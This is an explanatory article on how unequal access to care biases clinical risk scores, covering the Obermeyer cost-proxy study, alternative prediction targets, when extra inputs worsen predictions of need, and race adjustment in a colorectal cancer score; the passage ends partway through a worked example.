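# Correcting clinical risk scores for unequal access to care: who is flagged as high-risk, and the trade-offs

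## How a risk score picks patients and how unequal access distorts it

A clinical risk score is a number that uses a patient's data to estimate their chance of a bad outcome or their level of need. Health services use these scores to decide whom to call for cancer screening, start on a preventive drug or offer extra nursing support. Some scores are short sums that a doctor can do on paper, while others come from machine-learning software run on years of insurance claims. Healthcare Dive reported that 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the United States had predictive AI built into their electronic records in 2024. Among hospitals that used predictive AI that year, 87% used it to identify high-risk outpatients, according to Healthcare Brew's *Use of predictive AI in hospitals is growing* (2025). Figures from ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy, show that the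 share using it to plan outpatients' follow-up care had risen by nine percentage points in a year.

Risk scores are calculated from records of patients' contact with doctors, so they are affected by access to care, meaning how easily a person can get medical care when they need it, given cost, insurance, distance, time and trust. Someone who puts off appointments has less in their medical record and lower bills than an equally ill person who keeps them, so they may get a lower score. Researchers have proposed several corrections, and each one changes who gets help.

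### From records to a flag

High-risk care management programmes give people with several serious illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. These programmes are expensive, so a health system has to choose which patients to enrol. *Targeting patients for multimorbid care management interventions* (Shadmi and Freund, 2013) describes three ways of choosing: doctors refer patients, patients fill in a screening survey, or a statistical model ranks everybody. Doctors know things that no database holds, but only about patients they see regularly. A model can rank everyone on a membership list without a survey.

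*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes one commercial model of this type in enough detail to trace every step. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this class to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

The inputs are the patient data that the score uses. Here they come from one year of insurance claims: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The developers left race out.

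The target is the recorded outcome that developers train the score to predict, here the patient's total medical cost in the following year. The health system ultimately wants to identify need, meaning how ill a patient really is, whether or not the record shows it. Need can't be looked up in a database, so the developers used cost as a proxy, a recorded quantity that takes the place of one they cannot observe. They also assumed, as is common in the industry, that the patients with the greatest need will benefit most from the programme. Without this assumption, they would have had to estimate how much each patient would improve if enrolled, which is much harder than forecasting cost.

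The developers next fit the score using past patients for whom they have both the inputs and the cost that followed. Software searches for the formula whose results come closest to those costs. If X is last year's claims and Y is this year's cost, the score estimates E[Y | X], the average cost among people whose claims look like X. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, call this reference class forecasting, meaning that an individual's risk is really the outcome rate in a group of other people with similar features. Similarity here means similar records, so a patient with few entries is grouped with others who have few entries, many of them because they are well.

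The last step is to apply a cut-off, the score above which the system flags a patient. The health system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied automatically identified everyone above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received background data on each one and considered whether enrolment would help. Doctors' judgement and eligibility rules still affect whether a flagged patient gets a place, but a patient below both cut-offs is not considered unless someone notices them another way.

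### A fixed level of risk or a fixed number of places

Cut-offs come in two sorts, and the same correction has different consequences under each.

A service can flag everyone above a set level of risk, as is done for statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs. According to an article from Stanford, most institutions follow a standard policy on the level of cardiovascular risk at which to prescribe them, and there is plenty of capacity because the drugs are widely available. Suppose the threshold is a 10% risk and 100 patients are above it. If a correction raises 15 more patients from 8% to 11% and leaves everyone else's score unchanged, the flagged group grows to 115 and nobody drops out. The drawbacks are more prescriptions, more side effects and the treatment of some people who would have stayed well anyway.

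Alternatively, a service can have a fixed number of places and fill them from the top of the ranking. If there are 30 places and a correction moves a patient from 45th to 20th, that patient gets a place, and the patient who was 30th drops to 31st and misses out. The service still takes 30 patients, however good or bad the correction is. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* shows this effect for hospital readmissions. A provider with limited time saw roughly the same number of patients whichever of two models ranked them, but the more accurate model filled those appointments with many more patients who were going to be readmitted.

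A percentile cut-off sets the share of patients who are flagged rather than a fixed level of risk. About 3% of patients are above the 97th percentile by definition, so moving one patient above the cut-off moves another below it. The care-management programme therefore effectively has a fixed number of places, even though its software doesn't specify the number.

Patients' interests also depend on how the score is used. Someone deciding whether to take a statin wants an accurate risk estimate, because an unnecessary drug would not help them. Paulus and Kent point out that when a service is rationed and most applicants would benefit from it, each patient has reason to want a high rank, and patients' claims on the service can conflict.

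### Calibration, sensitivity and the false positive rate

Researchers use the same three measures whenever they compare a score before and after a correction. The counts in the table come from an example by Paulus and Kent, in which 20 of 100 patients later have the outcome.

| | Have the outcome | Do not have the outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 64 | 68 |
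| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the score flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom the score flags, here 16 of 80, or 20%. Both depend on the cut-off. If the service lowers it, the score flags more patients, and each rate either rises or stays the same.

A risk score is well calibrated when its predicted risks match the share of patients who go on to have the outcome. For example, if a model predicts a 30% risk, the event should happen about 30% of the time (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025, *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*). In the table, half of the flagged patients had the outcome (16 of 32), as did about 6% of the others (4 of 68). A calibrated score would have given the two groups average predictions close to those figures. The definition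 doesn't involve a cut-off, which is one reason *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) treats calibration and classification as separate domains of performance. If the service sets the cut-off very high, a well-calibrated score can still miss most of the patients who will have the outcome.

Every count in such a table depends on recorded outcomes, which poor access to care can also distort. Suppose four of the 64 patients in the "not flagged, no outcome" cell have undiagnosed disease. True sensitivity is then 16 of 24, or 67%, but an audit that uses the same records will still show 80% and miss the problem. The true rate of disease among unflagged patients is about 12%, twice the recorded rate.

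### Where poor access enters

Unequal access distorts a risk score most directly through its target, the outcome the model is trained to predict. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) explains that a patient's care needs reflect their health, whereas their care costs reflect both their health and their access to care. Two people with the same illness but different access will tend to have different costs, so a model that predicts cost perfectly will rank them differently. More data does not help, because it only brings the estimate closer to average cost. Random differences between cost and need would mostly average out over many patients, but differences caused by unequal access consistently disadvantage particular people. This is called label bias, the systematic error that arises when the target differs from the outcome of interest in a way that depends on who the patient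 is.

A retired teacher and a warehouse worker have equally severe heart disease, but the teacher sees a cardiologist every three months and the worker, who loses a day's pay for each visit, goes once a year. The worker's medical bills are much lower, so a score trained to predict cost ranks the worker as healthier.

Less access to care does not lower every kind of cost. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients in their data had lower total costs than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, but higher costs from emergency visits and dialysis.

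Targets that don't measure spending can also fail. Many scores predict new diagnoses, which depend on someone looking for the disease. Paulus and Kent give the example of thyroid and breast cancer, whose recorded rates are higher in affluent communities than in underserved ones because doctors there look harder. If a health service used those records to decide where to aim screening, it could send more to people who already get plenty. That would produce more diagnoses among them, and the next version of the score would be trained on those diagnoses.

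Access also affects the inputs, because a condition that no clinician has recorded cannot raise a score. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) reports that most of the conditions examined were missing from the records more often when the patients reporting them had delayed care or struggled to afford it. Shadmi and Freund add that people in marginalised groups may see fewer specialists, have fewer expensive scans and fill fewer prescriptions because of the price. All of these are common inputs, and low use lowers the score.

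A patient's record may show no family history of cancer because there is none, because the clinician did not ask, or because the patient did not know, as Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) explain in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*. The absence is less reassuring for some patients than for others, yet a simple model gives it the same weight for everyone. In *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, a study of 522,105 primary care patients, the availability of family history information differed by sex, race and ethnicity, and preferred language.

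A woman's father died of bowel cancer, but the family never learned the cause of his death, so her record shows no family history. A screening score groups her with women whose parents never had the disease, and her invitation comes later than it should.

Some inputs reflect how much a person uses care and say very little about illness. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were all significant predictors, though none has much to do with stroke. They identify people who see doctors often, and people who rarely do will lack these records regardless of their actual risk of stroke.

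Patients with good access to care can also have sparse records, because some are treated in more than one place. In *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program*, Yang, Rodriguez and colleagues report a high likelihood that records from the institutions that recruited participants are missing a significant portion of those participants' care. A correction that treats every sparse record as a sign of unmet need will count some well-served patients as underserved because their files are at another hospital.

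Timing is the third route, and the hardest to spot because every entry in the record can be accurate. In *Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities*, Chiang, Shanmugam and colleagues (2024) distinguish groups of patients who start care only when their disease is more severe from groups who return less often at the same severity. The two patterns can overlap. Either one can mislead a model that assumes everyone starts care at the same stage of illness and returns whenever they feel worse, because under that assumption few visits suggest mild disease. By contrast, Chiang and colleagues suggest that when a patient in the emergency room has ambiguous symptoms and has travelled three hours to get there, the journey is a reason to suspect something serious.

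A man with heart failure first sees a doctor when he can no longer climb the stairs, then misses his follow-up because the clinic is two bus rides away. His record shows one visit and one set of tests, much like the record of a man with a mild complaint who had no reason to return.

Many models make this worse by using only the past year or two of data. A patient who comes every eighteen months may have no visits in that period when the software computes the score. In low- and middle-income countries the delay can be much longer. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that records there may document hypertension, diabetes or kidney disease only once it is advanced.

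The three routes often occur together. A missed appointment can remove both a blood test from the score's inputs and a diabetes diagnosis from its target. The score then predicts no diabetes, and because the record shows no diagnosis, the prediction counts as correct even if the patient has the disease.

### Race, insurance and neighbourhood as stand-ins

Adjusting a risk score for access requires a measure of access, but electronic records and insurance claims do not contain one, as Zink, Luan and Chen point out. Earlier research mostly used race or insurance status instead, and others use the patient's neighbourhood. All three are easier to obtain than patients' own answers about whether and why they put off care that year, but none is the same as access.

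Patients with insurance can still have trouble getting care. Obermeyer and colleagues studied only insured patients, but they still list transport, distance, jobs, child care and distrust of the health system among the likely reasons why some got less care than others. A neighbourhood measure can also miss differences in access, because it averages over people whose circumstances may differ widely. It gives the same value to a household with two cars as to one with none.

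Race is the most disputed stand-in for access. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor et al., 2023) describes race and ethnicity as a social construct whose links with use of care and with outcomes reflect structural racism and inequality. These links make race informative about access on average. But race is also associated with differences in how clinicians treat patients and in the environments where people live, and a model that has only race data cannot separate these from access. A correction that relies on race may therefore raise the score of a Black executive who lives across the street from a clinic but not that of a White farmhand who lives two hours from one. For the same reason, a rise in the number of Black patients flagged is only indirect evidence that a score better accounts for unequal access.

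## Changing what the score predicts

If cost understates some patients' need, the developer can use the same records and software to train the score on a different target. Much of the interest in this correction began with the 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues. The team had the commercial score's inputs, target and predictions, as well as data on the later health of the patients it had ranked.

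### Equal scores, unequal illness

The data covered all primary care patients in risk-based contracts at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Under these contracts, a hospital loses money if care costs more than planned. The main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White with no other race or ethnicity. This gave 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients, where a patient-year is one patient in one calendar year. The average age was 51. About 71% of patients had commercial insurance, and the rest had Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65.

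The researchers then asked whether Black and White patients with the same score went on to have the same outcomes. In symbols, the score is free of bias by this standard if

E[outcome | score, Black] = E[outcome | score, White].

Whether the score passes depends on which outcome goes into the formula. It passed with cost, the outcome it was designed to predict, so an audit that checked only cost would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 the following year and White patients had costs of $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

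Black patients were in worse health than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the programme identified patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Test results also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over several weeks, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers calculated that these gaps imply differences in mortality of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for HbA1c.

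Both results can hold because Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients. The difference was $1,801 per year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 between those with the same specific conditions. Comparing average costs alone would have hidden this, because Black patients' average cost was about 12% higher ($8,442 against $7,540), but they also had 58% more active conditions (1.90 against 1.20).

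Autor (2025), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, a set of lecture slides, expresses label bias in symbols. From here on, let Y be need and Y′ the proxy. The proxy can be right on average across all patients, so that E[Y′] = E[Y], and still be too low for one group and too high for another:

E[Y′ − Y | Black] < 0 and E[Y′ − Y | White] > 0.

Leaving race out of the inputs does not prevent this, because the other inputs can carry much of the same information.

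### Two estimates of who would be flagged

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of a correction in two ways, and the results are easy to confuse. The better-known result, a rise in the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that did not use a new score.

The simulation compared a White patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. The swaps continued until Black and White patients near the cut-off were equally healthy. In a programme with 1,000 places, raising the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5% would move 288 places from White to Black patients. The Black share also rose at every other cut-off above the 50th percentile.

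The simulation shows how large the gap in health was, but no health system could choose patients this way. It used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which nobody knows at enrolment. It also swapped patients in one direction only, so it never brought in a very sick White patient from below the cutoff.

For the second method, the researchers trained three new scores, using the same procedure and changing only the target. REFORMS's *Checklist for reporting ML-based science*, which uses this study as a worked example, gives the details. The researchers fitted each score to 149 inputs from the previous year with lasso, a form of regression that gives weak predictors little or no weight. They used two-thirds of the data for training and the rest for testing, with no patient in both parts. Like the commercial score, the new scores did not use race as an input.

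The three targets were total cost; avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays; and health, measured by the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each new score.

| Target of the score | Black patients among those flagged | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
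|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions raised the Black share from 14.1% to 26.7%. That is 126 more places in every 1,000, less than half the increase in the swap simulation. The simulation's 17.7% baseline comes from the commercial score, which its manufacturer trained on national data, while the 14.1% comes from a new cost score trained on this hospital's patients. Subtracting 17.7 from 26.7 would therefore mix results from two different scores.

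The chronic-conditions score was worse at identifying patients with high total costs. The patients it flagged accounted for 12.1% of total costs, compared with 16.5% for those flagged by the cost score. But they had 14.8% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 10.5%. Their share of avoidable costs was almost the same (18.2% against 18.7%), so a programme meant to prevent emergencies would lose very little by switching.

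Doctors also had a say in enrolment, so they could have corrected the score's mistakes. The programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. To estimate the doctors' effect, the researchers simulated picking patients at random within each percentile of the score, at the rate the programme had actually enrolled them. Black patients made up 18.3% of this simulated group. Their share rose to 26.9% when the simulation picked patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each percentile, and to 29.2% when it ignored the original score and picked those with the worst predicted health overall. By these figures, doctors corrected only a small part of the bias, although the simulations could not include every administrative and personal reason why a patient did or did not enrol.

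The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then tried using an index that combined predictions of health and cost as the target, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

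That is a large improvement on a national dataset. However, the measure of success was the number of chronic conditions, and the new target also included a measure of health. A score trained partly on recorded illness should do well when tested on recorded illness. This result does not show how much the score helped patients whose illnesses were not recorded.

### A diagnosis also depends on care

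Zink, Luan and Chen found that diagnoses are missing more often from the records of patients who have delayed care, so a target based on diagnoses can still understate need. In its example, REFORMS gives a hypothetical description of the health target as the number of conditions for which the patient used care. Under that definition, someone who went all year without treatment for diabetes would count as not having it.

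A count of diagnoses is still usually a better proxy than cost, because one visit can be enough to record a condition, whereas cost rises with every visit. Suppose two patients have the same four illnesses. One sees specialists every month, has bills of $12,000 and has all four illnesses on record. The other sees a doctor once a year, has bills of $4,000 and has three on record. The second patient looks one-third as ill as the first by cost and three-quarters as ill by diagnoses, which is closer to the truth but still too low.

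If doctors missed more illnesses in Black patients than in White patients, the real gap in health at the 97th percentile was larger than the 26.3% found in 2019, and the score trained on chronic conditions still ranked some Black patients too low. The blood tests are a useful check because they do not depend on a doctor entering a diagnosis. But patients have to come in for a blood test, so people who never came in are missing from both comparisons.

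Late diagnoses cause a similar problem. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026), which uses data from the research database UK Biobank, is about the delay before a disease appears as a diagnosis code and how that delay hinders researchers searching records for cases. The delay also affects scores with a one-year target. If a patient develops kidney disease in March and a doctor first records it the following February, the target for the first year shows no disease.

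Some services have adopted another target, avoidable hospital use. The Hilltop Institute's *MDPCP Pre AH Risk Score Specifications and Codebook Version 2* (2020) describes a score that predicts the risk of a potentially avoidable hospital stay or emergency visit for patients in Maryland's primary care programme. Poor access can raise avoidable hospital use rather than lower it, because someone without a regular doctor may end up in an emergency department with a problem that a clinic could have handled. That may suit a programme meant to prevent such visits, but the score would still miss people who stay at home when they are ill.

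The programme itself can also distort any of these targets. If a nurse's visits keep a very sick patient out of hospital, the patient's bills fall, and a score trained on those bills will treat similar patients as low-risk. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) therefore defines the target for a care-management score as the patient's expected cost without enrolment, E[Y(0) | X], where the 0 means not enrolled. The distortion was probably small in the 2019 data because so few patients had enrolled, and Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect on their health measures.

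Even with a perfect measure of illness, developers who select patients by risk assume that the sickest benefit most. To select by benefit, they would need to predict Y(1) − Y(0), the difference between a patient's outcome with enrolment and without it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that selecting by risk can fit people's intuitions about who deserves help, which is a reason to prefer it even where it is less efficient.

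### When cost is the right target

Cost is the right target for scores meant to forecast spending. An insurer setting premiums or reserves needs to know what it will have to pay. If a member with serious heart disease rarely sees a doctor, the insurer's bill will be low, and a forecast based on the severity of the disease would be too high. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) accepts spending forecasts as a guide to pricing, reserves and risk adjustment, which moves money between insurers to reflect how costly their members are likely to be. It warns that predicted spending alone may be inappropriate for choosing who gets extra care.

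A risk-adjustment formula based on past spending will direct less money to people who got too little care. A government might want to pay more for these members so that insurers can afford to reach them. It would then have to decide what spending ought to be, which it can't do just by forecasting spending more accurately.

The case for predicting cost is weaker in care management, but it still has some merit. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice reasonable, since these programmes aim partly to save money and the patients with the highest future costs might gain the most. Spending is also concentrated, with about 5% of the US population accounting for roughly half of the country's health spending, according to *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models* (2025). Cost is also easy to find in insurance claims. A measure of illness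 requires someone to decide which conditions to include and how to weight them, since a plain count treats an underactive thyroid and heart failure as equal.

Care management does not seem to lower every kind of cost, which is a problem for the savings argument. The evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues review suggests that it mostly prevents sudden deteriorations that lead to very expensive hospital care, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. If so, predicting avoidable costs suits a programme meant to save money better than predicting total costs. In the hospital's data, switching to avoidable costs was enough to raise the Black share of flagged patients from 14.1% to 21.0%.

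### Whether vendors changed their targets

Public evidence on this is thin, and most of it dates from 2019 and 2020. News coverage collected in the AI Incident Database names the manufacturer as Optum. The company thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", saying the cost model was only one of many pieces of information and the doctor's expertise mattered most. The enrolment figures weaken that defence, because the Black share of enrolled patients at the hospital was only about one percentage point higher than if patients with the same scores had been picked at random. According to another report in the database, New York regulators told Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study.

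The researchers said in 2019 that they were working unpaid with the manufacturer to add better health measures to a future version. They also offered free help to other organisations wanting to remove bias from their algorithms, according to *Research Insights*, a summary from NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study. Milliman (2020), an actuarial firm that also sells risk scores, tested its own products using the study's definition of racial bias, though testing a score does not change what it predicts.

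Researchers have continued to predict cost since then. The 2025 paper on cost prediction aimed to build models that are more accurate and equitable across patient groups, particularly for people with high needs. Better accuracy would help with budgeting, but the 2019 score was biased even though it was well calibrated for cost in both racial groups. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* also uses cost as the outcome in its health-care example, but notes that cost is an imperfect proxy for need.

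In *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a June 2026 podcast episode from the health policy organisation KFF, Obermeyer discussed how far the industry had come since the study. A count of the scores in use that still predict cost would settle the question, but no vendor or regulator appears to have published one. A health system buying a score would need to ask the vendor what the score predicts.

### When an extra input makes a score worse

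Sometimes a developer has no usable measure of illness and has to keep cost as the target. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) showed in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that the choice of inputs can then reduce or worsen the bias. Developers commonly include every available input, expecting useful ones to improve the score and useless ones to do no harm. That holds for predicting cost, but an added input can make the score worse at predicting need.

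Let X be the inputs that a score already uses and Z the inputs that a developer is thinking of adding. As before, Y is need and Y′ is the proxy. The developer can choose between a full score and a short one, both trained on the proxy:

F = E[Y′ | X, Z] and S = E[Y′ | X].

Theorem 1 compares how far each score is from need, using the average squared error:

E[(F − Y)²] − E[(S − Y)²] = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2E[Cov(F, Y | X)].

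If the left side is positive, the full score is worse at predicting need. The first two terms on the right measure how much Z improves the prediction of cost, and together they can't be negative. The final term depends on whether, among patients with the same X, those with higher full scores also have greater need. It follows that

E[(F − Y)²] − E[(S − Y)²] ≥ −2E[Cov(F, Y | X)],

and the left side is strictly greater whenever the two scores differ. If the full score has no relationship with need among patients who share the same X, or a negative one, the short score wins. The better Z predicts cost in that situation, the more damage it does.

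Corollary 1 gives a simpler test for a single input that enters the full score in a straight line, so that F = f(X) + cZ for some function f and constant c. If the two scores differ, the short one has the smaller error on need when either

E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] = 0, or

sign(E[Cov(Y, Z | X)]) = −sign(E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)]).

The developer should leave Z out if, among otherwise similar patients, it has no average relationship with need, or if it is related to need and cost in opposite directions.

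In a small example of the first case, four patients each have five recorded conditions. Two live near a clinic and two live far away. Distance is unrelated to how ill they are, because in each pair one patient needs $8,000 of care and the other needs $12,000. But those who live nearby get $2,000 more care than they need, and those far away get $2,000 less. The short score uses only the number of conditions, so it predicts the average cost of $10,000 for everyone. The full score also uses distance.

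| Patient | Need | Actual cost | Short score | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, less ill | $8,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| Near, more ill | $12,000 | $14,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| Far, less ill | $8,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| Far, more ill | $12,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 |

With amounts in thousands of dollars, moving from the short score to the full score, which adds distance, lowers the average squared error in predicting cost from 8 to 4 but raises the error in predicting need from 4 to 8. The theorem gives the same increase for need. The variance of cost is 8 without distance and 4 with it, and the covariance with need is zero, so the extra error is 8 − 4 − 0 = 4.

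Including distance also changes the ranking. Suppose each recorded condition adds $2,000 to expected cost, and a fifth patient lives near the clinic and has four conditions. On the full score, which includes distance, this patient scores $10,000 and ranks ahead of both distant patients, who have five conditions each and score $8,000. Without distance, the fifth patient scores $8,000 and ranks last. If places are limited, including distance could give a place to someone with fewer illnesses because that person uses more care.

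Label bias alone isn't a reason to drop every input related to access. For a single input in a straight-line score, the theorem's equation reduces to the rule of thumb that the input improves the prediction of need only if its effect on need is in the same direction as its effect on cost and more than half as large. In the example, living near the clinic raises cost by $4,000. If people nearby also needed $2,000 more care, the full score would do as well as the short one, and if they needed more than that, it would do better. Age may well pass this test, since older people tend to be sicker as well as more expensive. And if cost differed from need only by random noise unrelated to any of the inputs, adding inputs would generally help, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also show.

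The second case, in which an input is related to cost and need in opposite directions, can easily arise when the score already includes past cost. The paper's main example comes from policing. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences to build up the same record there, but is more likely to be arrested again.

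The same thing can happen with medical bills. Suppose two patients each had bills of $10,000 last year, but one lives next to a hospital and the other lives two hours away. The distant patient was probably sicker, since people who live far away tend to get less care for the same illness. If illness persists, the distant patient will probably be sicker next year too, but will again get less care than an equally ill patient nearby. A score trained to predict cost will be lower for this patient because of the distance, even though, among patients with the same past costs, those who live farther away tend to need more care.

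In the paper's 2023 preprint, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive formulas for the strength of these opposing relationships in a simple linear model where every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose that neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, and that the links from neighbourhood to arrest, from behaviour to arrest and from past to future behaviour all equal 0.4. Then, among people with the same arrest record, neighbourhood has a covariance of 0.31 with future arrests and −0.06 with future behaviour. The corollary applies even if the negative relationship with the true outcome is weak.

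If a score still predicts cost, adding information about access to correct it may lower the scores of people with poor access. Less is spent on their care, and the software will use the added information to predict that spending more accurately.

### Leaving inputs out of a care-management score

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on the dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues released with their study. The data are synthetic to protect patients' privacy, but the relationships between variables approximate those in the real records. They compared two models that predicted the following year's medical cost. The full model had 150 inputs, covering current health, past medical costs, age, sex and race, while the short model had 128, all about current health.

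They then filled a programme from the top of each ranking, varying the number of places. They counted patients as high-need if their records showed at least three chronic diseases in the following year. For every number of places, the short model's ranking put more high-need patients and more Black patients in the programme than the full model's did. The paper plots the number of high-need patients and the racial makeup of each enrolled group as curves without printing the values, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size.

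The improvement did not require changing the target, so this is a practical option for a health system that has only cost data to train on. It is hard to tell which of the omitted inputs mattered, because the short model dropped past costs and all the demographic variables, including race, at the same time. Black patients in the original data cost less than White patients with the same illnesses, so including race in a cost model may lower their scores. The commercial score, unlike the full model, did not use race, so removing only past costs from it might have a smaller effect.

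Both models and the definition of high need rely on recorded diagnoses, so the result applies only to patients whose illnesses reached the record.

To apply the corollary elsewhere, a developer needs to know how the input is related to both cost and need among otherwise similar patients. The developer can estimate the first relationship from the data, but the second is usually unknown because nobody has measured need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring need properly in a smaller group where that is affordable. The group might be too small to train a new score but could still be large enough to test whether a particular input helps. In a health system, this could mean examining a few thousand patients, including some who rarely come in, and comparing the full and short scores against what the doctors find.

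Where even that is impossible, they recommend simulating the true outcome under a range of assumptions. They did this with 25,918 felony arrest cases, varying how they assumed neighbourhood was related to future offending among people of the same age with the same number of past arrests. Predictions were better without neighbourhood when that relationship was negative, and better with it when the relationship was sufficiently positive. A developer of a medical score could do the same with distance or past cost, to see how strongly the input would have to be related to illness for including it to improve predictions.

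## Adding race, access or patients' own reports as inputs

Leaving inputs out can make sense when a score predicts cost, but some targets are more trustworthy. Most people who develop colorectal (bowel) cancer, for example, eventually get a diagnosis, even if it comes late. With such a target, the inputs are more likely to be the problem, and it may help to add one that indicates whose records are less reliable. Developers have tried race, measures of neighbourhood deprivation and patients' survey answers. Whether a score should use race is also a legal and ethical question, but researchers can measure how including it changes which patients are flagged.

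### Race and family history in a colorectal cancer score

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson studied 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 who had never had colorectal cancer. Of these, 69.1% were Black and 30.9% White. The Southern Community Cohort Study had recruited them between 2002 and 2009, mostly at community health centres in twelve southeastern US states. The researchers predicted colorectal cancer within ten years, counting cases that appeared in a follow-up survey, a state cancer registry or the national death index.

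Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a parent or sibling with colorectal cancer (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to answer "don't know" (7.2% against 4.4%). Yet they were slightly more likely to develop the disease within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%), although they were younger on average. The researchers took this as a sign that family history was less reliable for Black participants. The survey asked everyone about family history, so clinicians' failure to ask can't explain the gap. The gap may be wider in ordinary medical records, where clinicians may not always ask.

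They then built two scores. The race-blind score used the same inputs as a risk tool from the US National Institutes of Health, including age, sex, past screening, polyps, smoking and family history. The race-adjusted score added race, and it also let the weight on family history differ between Black and White participants:

log-odds of cancer = a + b·H + c·B + d·(H × B) + other inputs,

where H is 1 for someone with a known family history and B is 1 for someone who is Black. The fitted odds ratios were 1.80 for H, 1.38 for B and 0.56 for the combination. (With a disease this rare, an odds ratio is close to a ratio of risks.) Multiplying them gives each person's odds relative to a White participant who has no known family history and is otherwise the same.

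| | Race-blind score | Race-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| White, no known family history | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| White, known family history | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no known family history | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Black, known family history | 1.26 | 1.40 |

The race-blind score weighted family history too lightly for White participants and too heavily for Black participants. In the race-adjusted score, a known family history raised a White participant's odds by 80% and a Black participant's by only 2%.

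Among people in the top half of predicted risk, the Black share rose from 66.1% with the race-blind score to 74.4% with the race-adjusted one. The cohort was 69.1% Black, so Black participants went from slightly under-represented to somewhat over-represented. In a group of 1,000 people with the same racial mix, the race-blind score would flag about 48% of Black people and 55% of White people, while the race-adjusted score would flag about 54% of Black people and 41% of White people. About 42 more Black people and 42 fewer White people would be flagged, since a percentile cut-off fixes the total number flagged. The Black share also rose at stricter cut-offs, up to the top 1%.

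Adding race hardly changed the AUC, the usual measure of accuracy. The AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random person who develops the disease above a random person who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. It rose from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants and from 0.606 to 0.613 overall, and stayed about the same among White participants (0.612 and 0.613). Who is flagged can still change a lot, because adding the same amount to every Black participant's log-odds does not change their order among themselves, and so does not change the AUC within that group. It does affect calibration, which improved because the race-blind score had predicted too little cancer among Black participants and too much among White ones.

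### How much missing family history can explain

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson call the underreporting of family history among Black participants an important contributor to these results, but a simple worked example suggests that underreporting explains little of the change in who is flagged.

Suppose that 10% of the people in each of two groups have a family history, which doubles their risk of cancer from 1% to 2%. The records capture it for 90% of those people in the well-recorded group and 50% in the poorly recorded group. Of every 1,000 people in the well-recorded group, 910 have no recorded history, including 10 who do have a family history. About 9.2 cancers would be expected among these 910 people, a risk of 1.01%. Of every 1,000 people in the poorly recorded group, 950 have no recorded history, including 50 who do have a family history. About 10 cancers would be expected among them,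 a risk of 1.05%.

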